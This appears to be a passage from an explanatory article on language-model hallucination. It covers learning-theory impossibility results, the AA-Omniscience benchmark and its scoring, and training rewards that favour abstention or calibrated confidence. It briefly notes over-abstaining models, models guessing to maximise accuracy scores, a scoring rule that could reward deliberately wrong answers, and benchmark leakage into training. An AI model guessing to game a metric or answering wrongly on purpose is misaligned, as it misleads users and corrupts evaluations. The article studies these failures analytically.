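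The result holds without any assumption about probabilities, and it shows that a system learning only from true examples need not keep making errors forever. However, the innermost language may contain only a very small part of *K*.

### The trade-off between validity and breadth

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves that some such loss is unavoidable, using a collection of languages made up of integers. One language contains all the integers. The others each contain every integer from some starting point up, such as "0 and up" or "−1 and up".

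An algorithm can easily avoid all errors here by always naming the next number after the largest it has seen, because any language that contains a number also contains all larger ones. But the algorithm never names a number below those it has seen, so it may miss infinitely many valid ones.

Suppose that a better algorithm eventually settles on exactly the right set of numbers, whichever language the adversary has chosen. The adversary can defeat it as follows:

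1. Reveal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, as if the language were "0 and up". At some point the algorithm must settle on the numbers from 0 upwards, since that may be the whole language.
2. Then reveal −1 and carry on with 0, 1, 2 and so on, going further than before. At some point the algorithm must settle on the numbers from −1 upwards.
3. Reveal −2, and continue in the same way for ever.

Every integer appears eventually, so the language is the set of all integers. But the algorithm keeps returning to a set with a lowest number, which leaves out infinitely many valid integers, so it never settles on the right set. Charikar and Pabbaraju's proof is stronger than this sketch because it allows the algorithm a finite number of errors and gives it credit for numbers that have already appeared.

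*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) extends the conflict to every collection for which Gold and Angluin's task is impossible, and to examples that arrive at random. Its theorem covers all generators that write one token at a time, including language models that call other programs. If such a generator could produce all of *K* and nothing else, one could identify *K* by checking which strings it can produce, which is impossible for these collections. If the generator is allowed to omit some valid strings, the probability that it can produce an invalid one falls exponentially with the number of examples.

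An expert-level system does not need this kind of completeness. It can give up some breadth by abstaining on questions an expert could not answer either, though it risks giving up too much, as Luna did.

A better compromise is possible, at least in theory. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can end up covering a vanishing share of *K*, whereas a newer one by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of *K* for any countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because strings that the adversary shows first don't count toward its share.

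Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the algorithm also sees examples of invalid strings. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable collection. In the example with integers, learning that −2 belongs to the language and −3 does not is enough to identify it. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for training models on human feedback, which can provide such negative examples, though only for errors that people notice.

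### Error rates and new statements

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang also let the algorithm keep making errors for ever, but only at a limited rate. An algorithm that errs only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making errors, but their share of all outputs shrinks towards zero. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that error rate but no lower. In another collection, the adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a correct string. An algorithm could lower its error rate by repeating a few safe strings, so they also analyse a version without repeats and again find such a collection for every rate.

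These collections are all uncountable, meaning they contain too many languages to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, because programs are finite texts, but an endless register of people's birthdays gives an uncountable one if any combination of dates might be true. Arbitrary facts are again the difficult case. The game also requires the algorithm to output a string at every step, so it cannot abstain.

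Kalai and Vempala showed that calibrated models hallucinate. In *Innovation*, Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava ask whether a badly calibrated model could avoid this. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training text. In this framework the training text contains only truths, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that the converse also holds with high probability, and so call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. Bad calibration therefore helps only if the model stops saying anything new, and more training text does not help a model that continues to innovate. They credit *No Free Lunch*, a paper by Wu and colleagues on learning non-hallucinating generative models, with an earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable, which also does not require calibration.

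The step from innovation to hallucination still assumes regularity, which here means that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, so it does not apply to statements that follow a rule, such as sums. The framework also defines truth by the source of the text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it states a fact that Wikipedia lacks. As with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a model can still avoid hallucinating by searching or abstaining.

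### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He accepts that hallucinations can become very rare in a "closed world", where the patterns in past data continue to hold. In an open world, time, space and the range of tasks are unbounded, and past experience guarantees nothing. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

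Bowen Xu also cites Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem (1997), a different work from the one by Wu and colleagues. According to the theorem, no optimization method is better than all others on every kind of problem. Xu infers that without some assumption about future questions, nobody can say that one way of generalizing from the training data is better than another.

He distinguishes three sources of error. False memorization contradicts something in the training data, and developers can correct it because the data are finite. False generalization extends a pattern to a new case where it does not hold, and he considers this unavoidable. The third source is facts that change, as when a model names Chang'an, a former capital, as the capital of China. He classes this as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. The user still gets a false statement presented as fact, but a search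 can correct it.

One of two replies Bowen Xu anticipates is to train a second model to detect errors. He objects that the detector would also have to generalize and would make mistakes too. That is true, but two imperfect systems can do much better than one. If a generator errs in 1% of its answers and a detector independently misses 1% of those errors, one answer in 10,000 is an undetected error. In practice the two may fail on the same questions, which would leave more errors undetected.

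The other reply is abstention. Bowen Xu objects that a system that abstains on everything it has not memorized is just a database. A system given 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. But a system can apply rules like these and still abstain where it has no reliable rule. It can also limit what it claims. "The turkey has been fed every morning so far" remains true whatever happens next, as does a statement that someone held an office on the date of the source.

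Bowen Xu accepts that more data and careful optimization can make hallucinations rare or negligible in a restricted domain. But his argument rules out a guarantee of zero errors on every future question of every kind, which no human expert could give either.

The table compares these results with the system defined at the start, which has to match experts but may abstain and consult sources.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Does it rule out the system? |
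|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The truth may be any computable function; the model learns only from examples; abstaining counts as an error | Every model errs on infinitely many inputs in some possible world | No. It gives no error rate for the actual world |
| Negligible error (Suzuki) | Inputs follow a given distribution; data and algorithms are good enough | The probability of hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes | No. It supports a very low error rate, though not zero |
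| Generation in the limit (Kleinberg and Mullainathan) | Countable collection; true examples only | Errors stop after finitely many steps | No. But the algorithm cannot tell when they have stopped, and may cover little |
| Validity against breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues; Charikar and Pabbaraju) | True examples only; certain collections, including most of the interesting ones | No generator can avoid errors and also cover everything valid | No, because an expert-level system need not cover everything |
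| Hallucination rates (Panigrahi and colleagues) | Uncountable collections; no abstention | Some collections force errors at a given rate | No. But it shows the cost of having to guess |
| *Innovation* | Unseen statements are all equally likely to be true; true statements are rare among possible ones | A model that says anything new almost certainly hallucinates | Only if the system guesses arbitrary facts from memory |
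| Open world (Bowen Xu) | Unbounded future and tasks; past patterns may fail | Some false generalization is inevitable | Yes, if "never" covers all future questions; no, if it means a stated rate in a stated domain |

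## Tests of answers given from memory

The theorems on training explain why a model makes errors, but they don't give the error rate of any chatbot people use. Researchers estimate that rate by asking models questions with known answers. In the simplest tests, the model may reason before replying but has no search engine, documents or calculator, so everything it says comes from its weights.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced a large test of models without search, gives a reason to run such tests even though most commercial chatbots can search: a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search for it well. For example, a programmer who mentions "MCP" usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A model with no knowledge of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and base its answer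 on irrelevant pages. A model also has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it decides to search.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third mark made the test useful for studying hallucination, because it separates wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. Without it, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini would have looked almost equally reliable.

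People wrote SimpleQA's questions, so the test is slow to extend to new subjects or to update once models have learned the answers. Most of its successors try to avoid this delay by having a language model write the questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Artificial Analysis now runs on most major models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers picked these domains because people increasingly use language models in them and the work depends on exact facts. The six domains together account for 44% of US wages.

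An automated program used GPT-5 to write questions from facts in official documentation and other well-regarded sources, then revised or deleted the poor ones. Each question had to have one short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number, and make sense to someone who had never seen the source. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the program revised the question to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since even an excellent Python programmer has no reason to know that.

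The researchers also wanted the questions to be hard, at a level they describe as answerable only by an expert in the field. They ran the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was difficult enough.

The test prompt names the topic, requests an answer without an explanation, and states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It does not specify how many points are lost for an error, so it falls short of an open rubric. A second model then grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a response like "I'm not certain of the exact value" as not attempted.

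A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention in both the AA hallucination rate and the net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

A model that always abstains also scores zero. In November 2025 that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, a weakness in the scoring that the researchers acknowledge. No tested model came close to always abstaining, although the most cautious attempted only 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

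### Scores in November 2025

Only three models scored above zero when the test appeared. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The other models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The table uses the accuracy and AA rates published for four of the models by Jackson and colleagues and in the Artificial Analysis announcement. The last two columns are calculated from those rounded figures and ignore partial answers.

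| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest AA rate of any model at launch and made the fewest errors of these four. But it got so few questions right that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, the highest share of the four.

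The results also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper relative of Grok 4, came seventh in science and sixteenth overall. A system that has to match experts in any field a user asks about would need to do well in all six domains, but a model can have a good overall score and still do poorly in one of them.

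General ability did not predict reliability well. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills, but did badly here because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that trailed the leaders on most tasks, beat several stronger models because it declined to answer more often.

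### The rise in net scores

The best score rose quickly over the next year. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 40 for Claude Fable 5, seven points above the previous leader. By early September, its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. On 1 November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

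The November figures come from a different set of questions. Version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that most models could already answer, along with the 600 it had published to let developers test their own models. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

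Fable 5.1 is an exception, since its published score rose from 43 to 46. The corrections may have helped it, because a model that answers correctly loses a point whenever the answer key is wrong. Its three-point rise also suggests that the new questions explain only part of the ten-point gap between September's leader and November's. Even September's 44, on the original test, was 39 points above the best score of the previous November.

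Smaller differences are less reliable. Jackson and colleagues tested some models ten times and found that scores barely changed between runs, which justified running the test only once per model. But a different set of 3,000 equally suitable questions would give somewhat different results. For a model with Fable 5.1's mix of right and wrong answers, this produces a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two points by which it trails Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

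Some scores also reflect answers from more than one model. Fable 5 passes certain requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its safety filters flag them. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The Fable 5.1 results also come from a configuration with a fallback model.

Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks it first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. AA-Omniscience contributes only 15% of that index, so a model can rank first because of its coding or office work without recalling facts more reliably than its predecessor.

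### More knowledge or more abstention

A model's net score can rise because it knows more or because it guesses less. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that 22% by the 32% of questions it does not get right gives an AA rate of about 69%.

For Carbon, the leaderboard gives a net score of 54 and an AA rate of 11%. If *c* is its accuracy and *i* its share of wrong answers, both in per cent, then *c* − *i* = 54 and *i* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*). Solving these gives *c* ≈ 59 and *i* ≈ 5. All the derived values in the table are calculated from rounded figures, with partial answers counted as abstentions.

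| Model, November 2026 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | AA hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right per hundred than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Carbon has the higher net score because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for an error. Under that rule Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon about 56, a tie given the rounding. If an error did ten times as much harm as a right answer did good, as it might with drug doses, Carbon would score about 13 and Fable 5.1 about −152.

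Fable 5.1 has a higher AA rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, 69% against 48%, but it answers fewer questions wrongly, 22% against 31%. The comparison is rough because the two models took different versions of the test. It still suggests that Fable 5.1 improved by recalling more facts, and that it may have become more likely to guess when it can't recall the answer. Carbon leads because it declines to answer more often.

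Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has a lower AA rate than Carbon on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard (4% versus 11%), although a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says Carbon's is the lowest. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. With an AA rate of 4%, this means it answers no more than about half of the questions correctly. It answers only about 2–4% of all questions incorrectly because it abstains on roughly half of them or more.

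Carbon was also not generally available when these scores appeared. Tom's Hardware reports that Google offered it first to organisations working on cyber defence, with wider access to follow.

### Model size

Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones got more questions right but did not consistently have lower AA rates. Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion weights, beat models of similar or greater size. This fits the theory of why models hallucinate. A bigger model can store more facts, but whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer depends largely on its training after pretraining.

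Artificial Analysis measured the lowest AA rate of September 2026, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model whose name indicates about a billion weights. Two other small models had rates of 12% and 13%. The 1% rate means that when MiniCPM5-1B did not give the right answer, it abstained or gave a partial answer 99 times in 100. A model of that size can hold only a small fraction of the facts that a leading model holds, so its rate is probably low much more because it abstains than because it knows the answers. It may be close to a real version of Luna, the spoof model that never hallucinated because it hardly ever answered.

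The Intelligence Index rewards this behaviour to some extent. Artificial Analysis weights accuracy at 10% and non-hallucination (1 minus the AA rate) at 5%, so a model that always abstained would earn a third of the points available for AA-Omniscience.

### Questions with no right answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the test shows whether models guess at real facts they don't know. It does not show how they respond to questions with false premises, such as requests to explain a theory that nobody has proposed or to call a function that a software library does not contain. A model should point out the false premise in these cases, and it is fabricating if it answers as though the premise were true.

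A model can have one of these two abilities without the other, as the HalluHard experiment with invented and obscure subjects showed. A model that detects invented names may still guess at the date of a little-known court case. A model can also get a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible requests by refusing everything, so such a test needs to include some similar requests that the model can fulfil.

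### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Mistakes in a test matter more when a model makes few errors. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers in AA-Omniscience were wrong, the rate that The Decoder gives for SimpleQA. A model that was always right would then score 94 instead of 100. Carbon attempts about 63% of the questions, so it could lose up to 1.9 points in accuracy by answering correctly where the reference answers are wrong. That would account for about 40% of its recorded errors. Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions in version 1.1 but may have missed others.

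The grader makes errors too. Jackson and colleagues initially used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more often than the three alternatives they tried, including GPT-5. They published its instructions, which contain some conflicting examples. The grader should accept "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. Another example accepts "1.75" for the height of a man who is 1.73 metres tall, although the instructions elsewhere require numbers to match to the last significant figure.

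Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice since then, first to a newer Gemini model and then, in August 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement and reported that the August update, which covered several tests, raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). More accurate grading may therefore explain part of the rise since November 2025, but the effect is far too small to explain most of it. The relative effect could be larger for a very reliable model. If the grader misjudged 1% of the 3,000 responses, it would make 30 mistakes, compared with the roughly 140 Carbon responses it marked as incorrect.

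GPT-5's role in writing the questions may also have biased the results. Jackson and colleagues note that its style might suit OpenAI's models. The difficulty filter may instead have lowered the scores of the 2025 models. If the researchers kept questions because those models got them wrong, the selection partly explains the low scores at launch, and later models would have looked better even without being more reliable in general.

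### Leaked and saturated questions

A model can also do well because it has seen the test. If the questions and answers are on the web, a later model may learn them in pretraining, and its score will overstate how much it knows about everything else. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason. When it introduced version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions, and reported a correlation of 0.991 and a difference of 0.2 points between the averages. This shows that the public questions are representative. It also provides a baseline, because a model that later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones.

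Saturation causes a different problem. A question that every leading model answers correctly doesn't help rank them, so test designers replace it with a harder one. This makes sense for ranking, but it makes the error rate depend on how hard the designers choose to make the test. Carbon's 5% error rate is for questions selected to be hard, after an explicit invitation to abstain. It may be wrong less often on everyday questions and more often when a user presses for an answer.

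### Short questions and expert work

AA-Omniscience measures the recall of isolated facts, which is only a small part of what experts do. One example question in the grader's instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. A good property lawyer might well not know, but could find out in minutes. An engineer would likewise look up the heating value of coal coke in a table. Jackson and colleagues report no scores for human experts, and people working from memory would probably do badly outside their own specialities. The results therefore don't show whether any model is better or worse than an expert who can consult sources.

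The questions are also in English, and many come from American and British sources. They don't test diagnosis, legal argument or design, and none depends on an earlier turn in a conversation. HalluHard tests some of what they leave out.

Errors add up in longer documents. If each claim had the same 7% error rate as the answers Carbon gave on this test, a paragraph with ten independent claims would be free of errors only about half the time. Most claims in a real document are easier than these questions, so the true share of error-free paragraphs should be higher. To measure it, researchers have to check longer answers claim by claim instead of using an answer key for short questions.

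## Experiments that reward models for saying they do not know

Gemini 4 Carbon leads AA-Omniscience mainly because it abstains where other models guess, but most tests give developers no reason to train a model that way. On a test scored by accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. For example, a model that names a random date for each of 1,000 birthdays it has never seen will get two or three right on average, outscoring an otherwise identical model that admits it does not know.

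Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, whatever the model believes about the right answer. The argument also applies to models with search, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful and guessing then still scores better on average than abstaining. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so replacing guesses with abstentions can make a new version look worse.

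### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), two sets of mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software. SWE-bench runs tests on the repaired program, so a model that admits it found no solution scores zero, the same as one whose repair fails.

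The tenth benchmark, WildBench, scores responses to conversations from real users on a 10-point scale. A response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, which is probably where "I don't know" would fall. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a guess can score higher than an abstention.

One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Kalai and colleagues object that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that gets every question wrong but gives each answer 0% confidence has no calibration error.

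Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI have both used several of them to present new models. OpenAI argues that separate hallucination tests will have little effect while the main tests keep rewarding lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis gives non-hallucination a small weight in its main index, which is a step toward fixing this problem.

### Putting a price on errors

Some exams discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero only if

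*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold, *t*. The table shows what a model should do if it is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

A penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer raises the confidence threshold for answering to 90%. A test can create the same incentives by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and *t* for an abstention, where *t* is the threshold. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because answering earns only 0.6 on average.

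Error penalties are an old idea, but most tests that used them did not disclose the penalty to the model. The choice of a hidden penalty can decide which model wins, as with Carbon and Fable 5.1. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state how the test scores errors and abstentions. The best policy is then the same under every penalty, which is to answer only when the chance of being right is above the threshold set by the stated penalty.

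Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's cautious GPT-5-mini ordinary SimpleQA questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the question stated that only correct answers earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave roughly 62 more answers, about 6 right and 56 wrong, so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong.

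People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without such an instruction are closer to real use. Many users may prefer a doubtful answer to none, for example when they want ideas or can easily check the result. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they do not assign numerical values to these outcomes. Developers therefore still have to choose a default confidence threshold for users who do not state one.

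### Answering twice

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stating the penalty would make a method for reducing hallucinations look better. In February 2026 they gave the full set of SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
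3. If they are consistent, the system returns the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The method relies on a model's guesses varying more than answers it has learned, as when the chatbot gave three different birthdays for Kalai. The table shows results on ordinary questions that don't mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the rounded net score.

| Model | Right, answering once | Wrong, answering once | Right, answering twice | Wrong, answering twice |
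|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Answering twice cut errors by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed 3 to 13 correct answers per 100 questions, so all four models scored lower on accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 errors and 10 correct answers per 100 questions, so it is worth using if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter.

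The researchers then repeated the experiment with the scoring stated in each question. This table gives scores per 100 questions for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | No penalty, once | No penalty, twice | Penalty of 1, once | Penalty of 1, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

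Answering twice now improved every score, including accuracy. But in the runs without a penalty, the model was instructed never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking them for consistency. The small gains in accuracy therefore show that a system given the scoring rule can use its second answer differently, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With a penalty of 1 and without the method, Grok 4 scored 2 on ordinary questions and 22 on questions that stated the penalty, while GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18. All four models abstained more as the threshold increased, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero when it answered only once, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

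The paper names GPT-5 as the OpenAI model tested, but the instructions for its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy..."*, list GPT-5.2, so it is unclear which was used. The instructions also give the cost of the whole experiment as $2,779. In ordinary use, the method would more than double the work of answering each question, because the model writes two answers and then compares them.

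The main weakness of the consistency check is that a model may make the same mistake twice, because a false association from training can be as stable as a true one. When that happens, the answers agree and the model does not abstain. After the check, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 20% of all questions wrongly, which is more than a third of the answers it gave.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

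In other experiments, models responded much less to stated penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as the penalty rose, their average scores quickly fell below that of a model that always abstains.

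The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, which a model may recognise as unfamiliar, whereas a mathematics problem can look routine until the model makes a mistake. The wording of the rubric also differed. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining instead of setting a penalty for errors, although they got similar results in a small test of penalties.

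Models can also abstain too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%. That would be correct only if the model had less than a 10% chance of being right on almost half of the questions. In other studies the paper reviews, models responded more to an instruction to abstain than to the size of the penalty, and they abstained too often on true-or-false questions when an "Unknown" option was added.

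Models appear to have some information about their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on questions it had to answer, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, as if the model applied a threshold of its own. The difficulty is getting it to use the threshold stated in the question instead. Wu and colleagues, in another study covered by the review, found that models made better decisions when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

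### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning, unlike instructions, adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. When developers use it to improve reasoning, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This creates the same incentive to guess as an accuracy test does.

*TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which matches the net score. During training, the model responds to the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group average. Suppose two of four responses are abstentions and two are wrong. Under the usual reward, all four earn 0, so training favours neither kind. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.5. The abstentions are half a point above it and the errors half a point below, so training makes abstention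 more likely.

If the group contains a correct answer, that answer's reward is furthest above the average, so training favours it over abstaining. The reward can therefore encourage abstaining on some questions and discourage it on others. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention rose during training on one set of questions and fell on another.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different reward sizes across several models and sets of questions. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, and larger models handled the trade-off better. Some correct answers can still be lost, as they were in the answer-twice experiment.

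Some methods change the reward but give the model no explicit option to abstain. One penalises confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones, and another penalises responses that go beyond what the model knows. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that the lack of this option often leaves the hallucination rate high.

A large penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering altogether. With a penalty of 3, a model that gets 40% of its training questions right earns an average reward of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 if it answers everything, and 0 if it always abstains. Training may push it towards constant abstention before it learns which questions it can answer. Every response in a group then earns 0, so none is better than the average and the model gets no signal to start answering again.

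*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and proposes a repair. According to its full title, the collapse can also disable a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving too far from its original version.

The same problem arises in the opposite case, when the model answers a question wrongly on every attempt. Every response earns −1, so none is better than the average, and training on that question cannot favour abstention because the model never tried it. The model might still learn to abstain there from its results on similar questions, but the errors it makes most consistently are the hardest to correct this way.

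### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also report how confident it is and let the user or a separate rule decide whether to accept the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. A wrong answer with *q* near 1 loses almost a full point, while one with *q* = 0 loses nothing.

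If the model's answer is 60% likely to be right, its expected reward is 0.20 if it reports 100% confidence, 0.35 if it reports 50%, and 0.36, the maximum, if it reports 60%. In general, the best report is the true probability *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also earns more by giving answers that are more likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule for confidence has this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, another standard rule, could reward deliberate errors. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right scores about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

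Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning worsened calibration and that their method improved it. The method also helps with questions that a model always gets wrong, because a wrong answer given with 30% confidence receives a smaller penalty than one given with 90%. Training can therefore lower the model's confidence even if no response in the group is correct or abstains.

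*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar reward by averaging over many possible confidence thresholds, where the system abstains if the model's stated confidence is below the threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely and abstaining earns the credit that Kalai and colleagues use, the average is exactly (1 + R)/2, where R is the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Training for accurate confidence is therefore equivalent to training for every open rubric at once, provided that something outside the model applies the threshold.

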